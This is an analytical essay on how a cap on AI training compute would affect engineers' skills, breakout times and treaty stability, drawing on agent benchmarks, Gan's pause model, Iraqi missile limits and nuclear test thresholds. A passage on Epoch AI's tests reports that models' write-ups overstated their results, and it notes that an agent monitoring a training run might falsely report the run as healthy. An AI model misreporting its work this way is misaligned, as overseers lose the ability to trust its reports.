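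OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks they were given in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those in writing the code that serves models. Monitoring is close to the centre of frontier practice, since it includes noticing that a run has slowed down or that its loss looks wrong.

If a treaty lets companies keep using their existing models, some of this know-how would survive a cap of any height. A stored model's parameters do not change, so an agent that could monitor a run in 2026 could presumably monitor the same kind of run in 2036. MIRI's draft treaty would let companies keep serving old models, although its research restrictions might stop them from using agents to improve training. The AI Futures Project has suggested a milder rule, under which companies could use a model for AI research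 only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.

An agent with a 79% success rate would still have left human engineers 88 of the 419 unexpected interruptions in Llama 3.1's 54-day training run, probably including the worst ones, such as silent data corruption. The 79% is also OpenAI's own estimate, and it may be high because researchers hand over the tasks they expect an agent to manage. It applies to agents working on familiar systems with experienced colleagues nearby. After ten years under a low cap, the chips and software would be different and many of those colleagues would have left.

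Models have been tested more thoroughly on rerunning known methods. Anthropic points to CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and requires it to reproduce the results. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. A team returning to large-scale training would need this ability first, if it had kept its old code and data. But a large training run lasts months, and the longest tasks on which METR could measure Claude Mythos Preview took about 16 hours.

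Agents have done worse at inventing methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that already contained knowledge of the method did better but still did not fully solve the task. This suggests that a model can contain knowledge of a technique without being able to get its full benefit, so stored models may not be a complete record of how to train a model.

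The test did not involve keeping a large cluster running, so it provides little evidence about the monitoring figure. But the models' write-ups overstated their results, and an agent that did the same while monitoring a training run might report that the run was healthy when it was not. Epoch AI also tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work for a November report listed in its *Our latest work*. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

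Without breaking a cap, a laboratory could measure how much of the skill its agents have. Each year, engineers could deliberately cause faults in a job on a few hundred chips, as Meta did to test its diagnostic tool, and see whether an agent can find the faulty server and restart the job correctly without human help. The test would miss faults that appear only in jobs on 100,000 chips.

Know-how stored in a model is also easier to copy than know-how in people. A government that wanted to break a treaty would once have had to recruit or retrain a large team. With the parameters of a capable model and enough chips to run it, the government might need far fewer people. The loss of human skill under a low cap would then lengthen the breakout time less than it seems to, unless the treaty also restricted who could use the old models and for what.

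## How a fixed cap changes in effect over time

A cap of 10^25 FLOP that takes effect in 2027 will be the same in 2037, but engineers will have faster chips and probably better training methods by then. Faster chips reduce how much frontier engineering people can legally practice under the cap. Better methods make the permitted models more capable, which may lead governments to lower the cap.

### Two meanings of current skill

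Engineers might count as up to date if they can repeat the largest training run completed before the cap. A stricter standard might also require them to be able to run the newest and largest clusters, which a violator would use and a law-abiding country would use after a pause. The longer a cap lasts, the more these two standards differ.

If every country adopts a cap and everyone obeys it, the record for the largest training run stops rising. For example, if the largest run before the cap used 10^27 FLOP, the run-size ratio of a 10^25 cap stays at 1%. If only one country adopted the cap and the largest runs elsewhere kept growing fourfold a year, the ratio would fall to 0.06% in two years.

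Hardware keeps improving even if everyone complies with the cap. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of an AI pause, Gan (2026) assumes that installed compute doubles every six months throughout the pause, or grows about a thousandfold over five years. If the largest clusters grew at the same rate, engineers returning to work after five years would face machines about a thousand times as powerful as any they had used to train models, with unfamiliar memory, interconnects and number formats.

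Faster chips also give engineers less practice at handling interruptions under the cap. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 10,000 H100s about 29 days and, at Llama 3.1's failure rate, would have about 150 interruptions. With chips ten times as fast and equally reliable, the same run would take 1,000 chips 29 days, or 10,000 chips less than three. Either way, it would have about 15 interruptions.

### Better methods under the same cap

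The compute needed for a given ability falls each year, and Barnett cites estimates of the yearly drop ranging from 3 to 60 times. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that better data contributes too.

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study of pretraining between 2012 and 2023. The figure of 60 comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 that includes post-training. It tracks the least compute any model had needed to reach each of a series of scores on a broad index of benchmarks. The weighted average of the trends is about a 60-fold reduction a year, and the median is 16-fold. The trends for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, which led one critic to call the method unreliable. The same critic still forecast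 a reduction of about 13-fold over the following year for one score. The analyst's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

If the compute needed falls by a factor r each year, a run today matches one from t years ago that used r^t times as much compute. To match a run ten times its size at r = 3, a team has to wait

t = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time until a 10^25 run matches an earlier 10^26 run | Time until it matches an earlier 10^27 run |
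|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13.5 months |

Progress might be slower under a cap. Developers now catch up quickly partly because they can distill larger models and know that somebody else has already succeeded, but under a universal cap there would be no newer large models to copy. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. Below the frontier, better methods greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. This suggests capped teams could approach the old frontier fairly quickly but would find it much harder to pass.

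*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as partly a result of spending on compute, so slower growth in compute also slows the discovery of new methods. A cap on single training runs might slow discovery less, because small experiments would stay legal, though they wouldn't reveal methods that help only at large scale.

Better training methods can improve the models trained under a fixed cap, but they do not restore engineers' practice at keeping large clusters running. A 10^25 run in 2029 might produce a model as good as one from a 10^26 run in 2027, but on the same chips it would take a tenth of the chip-hours and have about a tenth of the interruptions.

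Some new methods make small training runs harder to engineer. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design created a serious communication problem on only 2,048 chips, so parallel training might stay difficult under a fixed cap. Fault recovery is less likely to stay difficult, because the number of faults depends mostly on the hardware.

### What sped up Anthropic's progress

The yearly rate may be rising. In an assessment published in November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The main evidence was Anthropic's AECI index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

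The estimate depends on the choice of data and method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. Including unreleased models also matters. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace.

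METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. A cap on run size would therefore not remove its main causes.

Suppose training compute had been growing fourfold a year and methods had been improving threefold, which together act like a twelvefold yearly increase in compute. If scores rise with the logarithm of this total, doubling the pace of score gains would require the total to grow by 12², or 144 times, a year. With compute still growing fourfold, methods would have to improve 36-fold. In under eight months, a run capped at 10^25 would then match an earlier 10^26 run. This is a rough calculation with illustrative starting rates, and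 progress on tests with clear answers may not carry over to messier work.

Tadepalli disputes METR's 80% figure for AI's share. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments, and counting this extra compute brings AI's share below half. If Tadepalli is right, limits on total research compute would be more effective. The dispute matters less for a per-run cap, which would leave both AI assistance and small experiments legal.

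### Lowering or raising the cap

Barnett argues that governments must lower the cap if dangerous models become trainable below it. To keep the ability of legal models constant, they would have to divide the cap by r every year, where r is the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability falls each year. If r is 3, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would fall after one year to 3.3 × 10^24, the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. If r is 16, it would fall to 6 × 10^23. If r is 60, it would fall to 1.7 × 10^23, which is too low to permit even SmolLM3.

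Permitted practice would shrink just as fast. At the slowest rate, a month-long run at the cap would need 10,000 H100s at first, 1,000 after 2.1 years and 10 after 6.3 years. Faster chips would reduce these numbers further. Restricting research could slow the decline but would also rule out some practice. Barnett also warns that if progress continued, dangerous training could eventually fit on one consumer chip, at which point no compute cap would work.

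Governments could instead raise the cap on a schedule to keep engineers familiar with new hardware. To match Gan's assumed growth in compute, the cap would have to quadruple every year, rising from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 20 months. But if methods also improved threefold a year, the permitted models would advance as though compute were growing twelvefold a year, the pace assumed above for the years before the cap. Raising the cap this fast would keep engineering practice current but give up most of the cap's restraint on progress.

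A rising cap makes more sense as a way to end a pause. If governments decided that larger models were safe enough, they could allow 10^25 FLOP, then 10^26, then 10^27, giving engineers enough time at each step to check their forecasts and repair their software. If developers returned straight to the largest available cluster, engineers would face all the new faults at once.

### Setting the cap by breakout time

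The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. A September 2026 proposal would apply the same idea to AI. The governing body would estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the permitted models to dangerous ones, rather than judge which models are safe. A model counts as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help, or if people could use it to carry out attacks with biological weapons. The body would set limits that keep the estimated time at two to three years or more, so that the actual time would probably still be at least one year if the estimate was wrong.

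The limits could be tightened or loosened. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the governing body could order the deletion of the most capable permitted model or reduce the number of chips anyone may hold. In the proposal's example, allowing GPT-6 with a given number of chips leaves about the same breakout time as allowing only Fable 5.0 with twice as many chips.

Deleting the stronger model but keeping the chips would let engineers maintain their skills by working with large clusters, while keeping the model and halving the chips would not. The proposal does not make this comparison. It assumes that a violator would be skilled, so any loss of skill would add an extra margin of safety. That assumption is prudent because nobody knows how fast such skills fade.

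AI breakout time is much harder to estimate than Iran's nuclear breakout time. Inspectors could measure uranium and count centrifuges, and having half the material did not make the other half faster to produce. But better AI models help build their successors, so the last stage of development may take much less time than the first. In September 2026, the proposal's author thought self-improving AI was one or two years away. A target breakout time of two to three years would therefore require going back to weaker models, and the author's instinct was to destroy GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models.

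### How compute growth shortens the response time

Gan's model describes a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop capability research but keep adding chips. If the follower secretly resumes, it advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. With research at a constant speed, it catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months, where G is the gap in capability, a is the monthly speed of the follower's own research and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Copying slows as the gap narrows, so catching up takes longer than six months. Gan borrows a figure of 12 months from the AI Futures Project. With a six-month lead, this implies that δG/a is about 3.9 and δ about 0.13.

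Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year of the pause. After one year, δG/a has halved and the formula gives 8.2 months. After two years, it gives 5.1 months. Gan's full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives 8.61 and 5.74 months. After two years, the visible gap between the countries is the same as at the start of the pause, but the leader has less than half as long to respond.

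Whether the agreement holds depends on the cost of monitoring. Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 for cooperation, 1.0 for an open race and 3.2 for a secret advance that nobody answers in time. A country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, that buys enough monitoring to detect a cheating rival at an average rate of 0.056 times a month. Deterring cheating requires at least a 32% chance of detecting it in time, which takes 6.89 months at this rate. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than a country gains by cooperating.

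| Change to the assumptions | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

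The general mechanism is more convincing than the dates. Gan says that no evidence guides some of the national values, and doubling a single cost removes the agreement. In the model, the leader also counts as having lost once the follower passes the leader's frozen position, even though a leader that waits out the full 36 months in Gan's simulation still reaches the most advanced AI first.

The growth in compute also depends partly on policy. Under the kind of agreement Barnett describes, new chips would go only to monitored data centres, so a secret programme might not get more compute each year. Gan's pause stops all capability research, whereas a cap leaves small runs legal. If those runs produced better methods, a violator could advance faster than the growth in chips alone would allow.

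Gan's equations have no term for engineering skill, so a country that quadruples its compute is treated as using the new amount as well as it used the old. If the follower's engineers lost half their effectiveness every year, that would cancel the yearly doubling in research speed, and the catch-up time would stay near 12 months. A smaller loss could also matter. If a secret programme that began in month 24 made no progress for three months while its engineers relearned how to run large clusters, the follower would, by Gan's figures, catch up after about eight months instead of 5.74. That is long enough for the agreement to hold.

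But the leader's engineers would also be out of practice. If they needed two months to get a large run going again, the agreement would fail after month 10.9, as the table shows. Equal losses on both sides would roughly cancel. The leader would have the least time to respond if its engineers had obeyed a low cap for years while the follower's had practised in secret.

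## Two arms-control limits that left smaller work legal: Iraqi missiles and nuclear tests

No government has yet enforced a training-compute cap, so the closest evidence of how engineers would fare under one comes from arms control, where governments have banned large weapons or tests and left smaller ones legal. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council let Iraq keep ballistic missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres. From 1976, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In the mid-1990s, Americans argued over whether a complete test ban should still allow very small explosions.

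### Iraqi missiles under 150 kilometres

The UN Security Council's ceasefire terms in *S/RES/687 (1991)* cite Iraq's use of ballistic missiles "in unprovoked attacks". They banned chemical and biological weapons outright, but banned ballistic missiles only if their range exceeded 150 kilometres. Iraq's main long-range missile had been the Al Hussein, a Soviet Scud that Iraqi engineers had modified to fly about 650 kilometres, so the limit was about 23% of the range they had already achieved.

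Iraq could also keep its missile factories and engineering teams, according to UNMOVIC (2006), the second of two UN inspection bodies there. The engineers developed two missiles under the limit. The Al Samoud burned liquid fuel and used the engine of the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. The Al Fatah burned solid fuel and drew on know-how from a 750-kilometre missile that Iraq had tried to build with Egypt and Argentina in the 1980s.

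Inspectors watched test flights, installed cameras and tagged equipment, but they found that a range limit alone was too weak for a missile still in development. A missile's range in a test depends on its fuel, its payload and how long the engine burns, and engineers can change all three later. Iraqi engineers had already doubled the Scud's range by adding fuel and shrinking the warhead. In 1994 the first inspection body, UNSCOM, therefore banned liquid-fuel missiles wider than 600 millimetres, and in 1997 it banned SA-2 parts in any missile aimed at ground targets. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the width limit was also chosen because inspectors thought a narrower missile could not carry a nuclear warhead.

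UNMOVIC says Iraq never formally accepted these extra rules but produced no missiles that broke them until the inspectors left in December 1998. An Iraqi official later said that engineers had worked round the range limit in late 1997 or early 1998 by twice testing a converted SA-2, which could reach 300 kilometres, on a low path so that it would land within 150. American investigators could not confirm his account.

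In 1993, an engineer named Muzhir Sadiq proposed a missile 750 millimetres wide, but UNSCOM's limit ruled it out. He took charge of the Al Samoud programme in 1999, after the inspectors had left. He had been legally barred from building his design for about seven years when a minister approved a version 760 millimetres wide, the Al Samoud 2, in June 2001. It first flew that August and reached the army in December.

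After the inspectors returned in November 2002, Iraq told them that the Al Samoud 2 had flown beyond 150 kilometres at least 13 times. A panel of missile experts unanimously concluded that both declared versions could exceed the limit (UN News, 2003), and UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles. It had supervised the destruction of 72 of the 97 declared missiles by the time the inspectors left in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion.

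The Al Fatah was harder to judge. Iraq gave it a design range of about 145 kilometres, but it exceeded 150 kilometres in at least eight tests and once reached 161. An Iraqi official blamed faulty insulation, which he said left room for extra fuel. The panel asked for more data, but the war began before UNMOVIC could rule. A developer that planned a training run just below a compute cap could cause a similar dispute, especially if regulators accepted estimates with a 30% margin, as the European Commission does.

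### What the permitted work preserved

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for banned weapons and questioned the people who had worked on them. The Group concluded that the 150-kilometre allowance had kept Iraq's missile scientists employed and its factories largely intact, which put Iraq in a position for "a potential breakout capability" (Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence, 2004). It had no indication that Iraq had started the permitted programmes of 1991 to 1998 for that purpose, but it concluded that by 2003 Saddam Hussein intended to rebuild a long-range force.

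Between 2000 and 2002 Iraqi engineers worked on several missiles far above the limit. They drew one with two SA-2 engines and a range of about 500 kilometres, and one with five engines and a range of up to 1,000. They also planned a large solid-fuel missile and a cruise missile, and none of the four reached production. The Survey Group and UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* (2003) between them give a fairly clear picture of which skills the permitted work had exercised and where it fell short:

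| Skill | Practised on permitted missiles | Still needed for longer ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Airframes and launchers | Designed, built and delivered to the army | Wider airframes for several engines |
| Liquid-fuel engines | Modified imported and salvaged SA-2 engines | Running engines in clusters, or building a larger one |
| Solid-fuel motors | Cast motors holding about 830 kg of propellant | Motors holding up to 5,500 kg |
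| Guidance | Stable flight using salvaged parts | A more capable system |

Guidance was a problem because small errors grow with distance. The solid-fuel design was supposed to miss its target by no more than 2% of the distance flown if the missile spun, or 3–5% if it did not. A 2% error is 3 kilometres on a 150-kilometre flight and 13 kilometres on a 650-kilometre flight.

Equipment also held back the solid-fuel work. UN rules limited propellant mixers to 210 litres, so the engineers had to fill each Al Fatah motor from about five batches. Quality was uneven, and about a tenth of the motors failed catastrophically when fired. A 5,500-kilogram motor would take about 33 batches of the same size. Several Iraqis told the Survey Group that Iraq had repaired a much larger mixer that inspectors had disabled. The engineers also tried to make a wide motor casing from part of an abandoned "supergun",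 but could not weld the ends on. One senior developer thought the missile could have been ready within five years.

This is good evidence that permitted work kept teams and factories together, but weaker evidence that it made the Al Samoud 2 possible. The engineers had built longer-range missiles before 1991, and they had help from Russian specialists and used about 380 imported engines. The slow progress on the larger designs is equally hard to interpret, because the engineers were short of equipment, had to work in secret and stopped when the inspectors returned.

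UNMOVIC (2004) had doubts about the Survey Group's evidence too. In its comments on the report, it objected that many judgements about Iraq's intentions lacked supporting information and that interviews about the long-range projects often conflicted. It described the drawings of clustered engines as rudimentary. An assessment quoted by Britain's Iraq Inquiry called the designs "credible", but found no evidence that Iraq had bought the 380 engines for them.

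Iraq's chemical weapons offer a rough comparison, since the UN banned them completely. Even so, the Survey Group concluded that Iraq had kept its expertise in researching, producing and weaponising chemical agents. If so, a total ban does not quickly erase skills, at least where a related civilian industry survives. UNMOVIC thought Iraq could have adapted some of its chemical plants for weapons only with major changes.

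### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974 and agreed to observe its limit of 150 kilotons, the energy released by 150,000 tons of TNT, from 31 March 1976. The United States carried out a series of high-yield tests in the month before that date. Developers who expected a compute cap might likewise rush to finish their largest training runs before it took effect.

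A modern nuclear weapon works in stages. Chemical explosives compress the first stage, called the primary, and start a fission chain reaction. In a process called boosting, a small amount of gas inside the primary then undergoes fusion, which makes the fission much more powerful. The energy from the primary ignites a second stage, the secondary, which usually provides most of the yield.

The 150-kiloton limit allowed designers to test this whole sequence. A test releases more than about 10 kilotons if the primary reaches full yield and ignites the secondary, according to *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995), a report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government. Designers could not test the largest weapons at full yield, so they had to infer their performance from smaller tests and records of earlier ones.

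The limit evidently left American weapon designers plenty of practice. Drell and colleagues count about 150 American tests of modern weapon types in the 20 years to 1995, most of them conducted under the treaty, and express high confidence in the weapons the United States planned to keep. However, that confidence also rested on more than 1,000 tests overall, many of them from before the limit, so it does not show what a team could have achieved with permitted tests alone.

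### Whether a full ban should allow very small tests

By 1994 governments were negotiating a comprehensive ban, and the United States and several other nuclear powers wanted it to permit tests with a tiny yield. The JASON group examined what American weapons scientists could learn at different levels:

| Yield | What a test could show |
|---|---|
| No chain reaction | How weapon materials behave under the relevant conditions |
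| Up to 4 pounds of TNT | At best, that a weapon is safe if its explosives go off accidentally at one point |
| Up to 100 tons | Part of the fission process before boosting |
| Up to 500 tons | Whether the boost gas ignites and starts to burn |
| Above about 10 kilotons | Whether the primary reaches full yield and ignites the secondary |

The group found little value in tests too small to start boosting. To keep the yield below four pounds, scientists would have to change the primary so drastically that they would learn little about the real weapon. A 100-ton test would be more realistic, but its results would be incomplete and possibly misleading.

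The best argument that Drell and colleagues heard was for tests of about 500 tons, and it concerned the ageing of weapons, which designers would have to manage for decades. Parts of a weapon deteriorate, and the replacements may be made by a different process, so nobody could be sure that a rebuilt primary would work as well as the original. If a 500-ton test showed that the rebuilt primary's boost gas ignited properly, designers could extrapolate with some confidence to the full yield of an identical primary.

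Drell and colleagues accepted this reasoning but thought it implied testing indefinitely, which its supporters might not want. The tests would be useful only if designers could repeat them on each rebuilt weapon for as long as the country kept an arsenal, because a few years of testing would improve their computer models but reveal nothing about parts made later. Allowing 500-ton tests indefinitely would turn the ban into another threshold treaty.

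They preferred to increase each primary's safety margin, the difference between the lowest yield it is expected to produce and the lowest yield it needs to produce, for example by replacing the boost gas more often. They also recommended close inspection of ageing weapons, laboratory experiments and factories able to replace parts. If a serious fault still appeared, the country might need a test above 10 kilotons, and it could withdraw from the treaty to carry one out.

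People also disagreed about the value of tests with explosive yields of a few pounds. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that followed nuclear policy closely, argued in *Hydronuclear Testing or a Comprehensive Test Ban?* that such tests are useful for assessing new designs and checking the safety of old ones, and that they could help a country develop simple fission weapons, including its first. This conflicts less with the JASON report than it seems, because Drell and colleagues assumed that the United States would develop no new weapons and asked only whether it could maintain the ones it had. Such tests may be valuable to a country new to nuclear weapons even if they are nearly worthless to an experienced one.

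Weapons experts did not all agree either. In a paper on low-yield tests, Cochran and Paine (1995) thank five specialists, including Ray Kidder and Theodore Taylor, for their views, and warn that these specialists may not share their conclusions. The Western States Legal Foundation, a disarmament group, feared that permitting tiny explosions would produce a threshold treaty instead of a comprehensive one.

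On 11 August 1995, eight days after the date on the JASON report, President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban with "true zero yield". He expected the decision to speed up the negotiations, and countries began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the following year. The zero-yield standard still allows experiments that stop short of a chain reaction, so weapons scientists kept some practical work even under a complete ban on explosions.

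The JASON group had access to classified records, so its findings are strong evidence about what a test of a given size can reveal. They are weaker evidence about whether people keep their skills, because Drell and colleagues considered staffing mainly as a condition for success. The group wanted steady funding and challenging research to retain experienced scientists, and warned that the field had "lost some of its glamor and excitement". In 1995 the country had also gone only three years without a test, so most of its designers had recent experience.

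### How far the comparison with AI goes

The people who wrote about these two limits were not thinking of AI, and any lesson for compute caps is an inference from their work. (The breakout-time proposal modelled on the Iran nuclear deal does make an explicit comparison, but with uranium enrichment.) The three kinds of limit differ in ways that affect how much skill survives:

| | Missile range | Test yield | Training compute |
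|---|---|---|---|
| What the limit measures | What the weapon can do | The size of the explosion | What goes into the model |
| Where small work resembles large | Airframes, fuels, single engines | Only in the stages that a test reaches | Loss, tuning, much of the software |
| What a larger step needs | A new design and bigger equipment | A weapon and a test site | More chips or more time |

The relative size of two nuclear tests can be a poor guide to how much more designers learn from the larger one. A 100-ton test is about 50,000 times as powerful as a four-pound one, yet Drell and colleagues thought neither was worth much. A 500-ton test is far more useful because it passes the point where boosting begins. Similarly, a training-compute cap at 1% of the frontier could preserve nearly all frontier AI engineering or very little of it, depending on whether something new happens between the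 cap and the frontier.

Pretraining loss doesn't seem to have a comparable threshold. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from runs with at most 1/10,000 of its compute, which would have been impossible if training had entered a new stage between those scales. Other parts of frontier work may have such thresholds, possibly including abilities that small models lack altogether and fault recovery on 100,000 chips.

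The argument for 500-ton tests also depended on testing a primary identical to the one in the weapon. Similarly, forecasts from small training runs work best when the large run uses the same methods. The approved-methods rule in MIRI's draft treaty would meet that condition, but like the programme the JASON group recommended, it would keep known designs in use without producing new ones.

Missiles are a better comparison for everyday engineering. Iraqi engineers below the limit designed airframes, handled fuels and launched missiles, much as a team below a 10^25 FLOP cap would prepare data and run a cluster. But a longer range demands a different machine. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the greatest range of a missile that burns out at speed v is

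R = v² / g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A range of 150 kilometres takes about 1.2 kilometres per second, and 1,000 kilometres takes about 3.1. If the exhaust leaves the engine at 2.3 kilometres per second, the standard rocket equation gives the share of the missile's launch weight that must be fuel:

1 − e^(−v/2.3)

This is 41% for the shorter range and 74% for the longer one, before allowing for losses during the climb. Engineers therefore need a much lighter structure, larger engines or several stages, and each requires equipment that inspectors can look for.

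A developer could exceed a compute cap with far less preparation. Ten thousand H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, and if nobody stops the run, it will reach 2 × 10^25 in another 29 with the same chips and software. Engineers working at the limit would already have most of the skills for that step. A hundredfold increase would take the same cluster nearly eight years, so the developer would need many more chips and people who could keep them working together.

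This difference makes secondary limits more important for AI than we would expect from the missile case alone. The UN inspectors' rules on diameter, parts and mixers correspond roughly to the proposed limits on computing speed and cluster memory. Such limits can also hinder permitted work. The mixer rule slowed work on a forbidden missile, but it made a permitted one harder to build and probably less reliable. Engineers became practised at filling a motor in five batches, a skill they would hardly have needed with a larger mixer.

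A range limit also has the advantage of staying effective as engineers become more skilful. A missile that can fly only 150 kilometres cannot reach a city 600 kilometres away, so the UN never had to lower the limit to keep distant cities out of range. Governments might, however, have to lower a compute cap as training methods improve.

Neither case can show whether people could learn frontier work entirely from smaller work, because Iraq's engineers had modified Scuds before 1991 and America's designers had set off much larger bombs before 1976. After a few decades under a cap, almost nobody in an AI laboratory would have done a training run above it. Young engineers would be more like the designers of a country's first weapon than the experienced designers the JASON group had in mind.

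Iraq was also a defeated country under sanctions, and UN inspectors could in principle go anywhere at any time. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* warns that many of its lessons may not apply elsewhere for this reason. It credits monitoring with stopping the missile projects that Iraq had hidden in 1992 and 1993, and says banned missile work resumed only while the inspectors were away. The United States and China would inspect each other under MIRI's draft treaty, and neither is likely to accept the powers that the UN had in Iraq. Weaker inspections would make it easier for engineers who had kept their skills through legal work to use them for illegal work.
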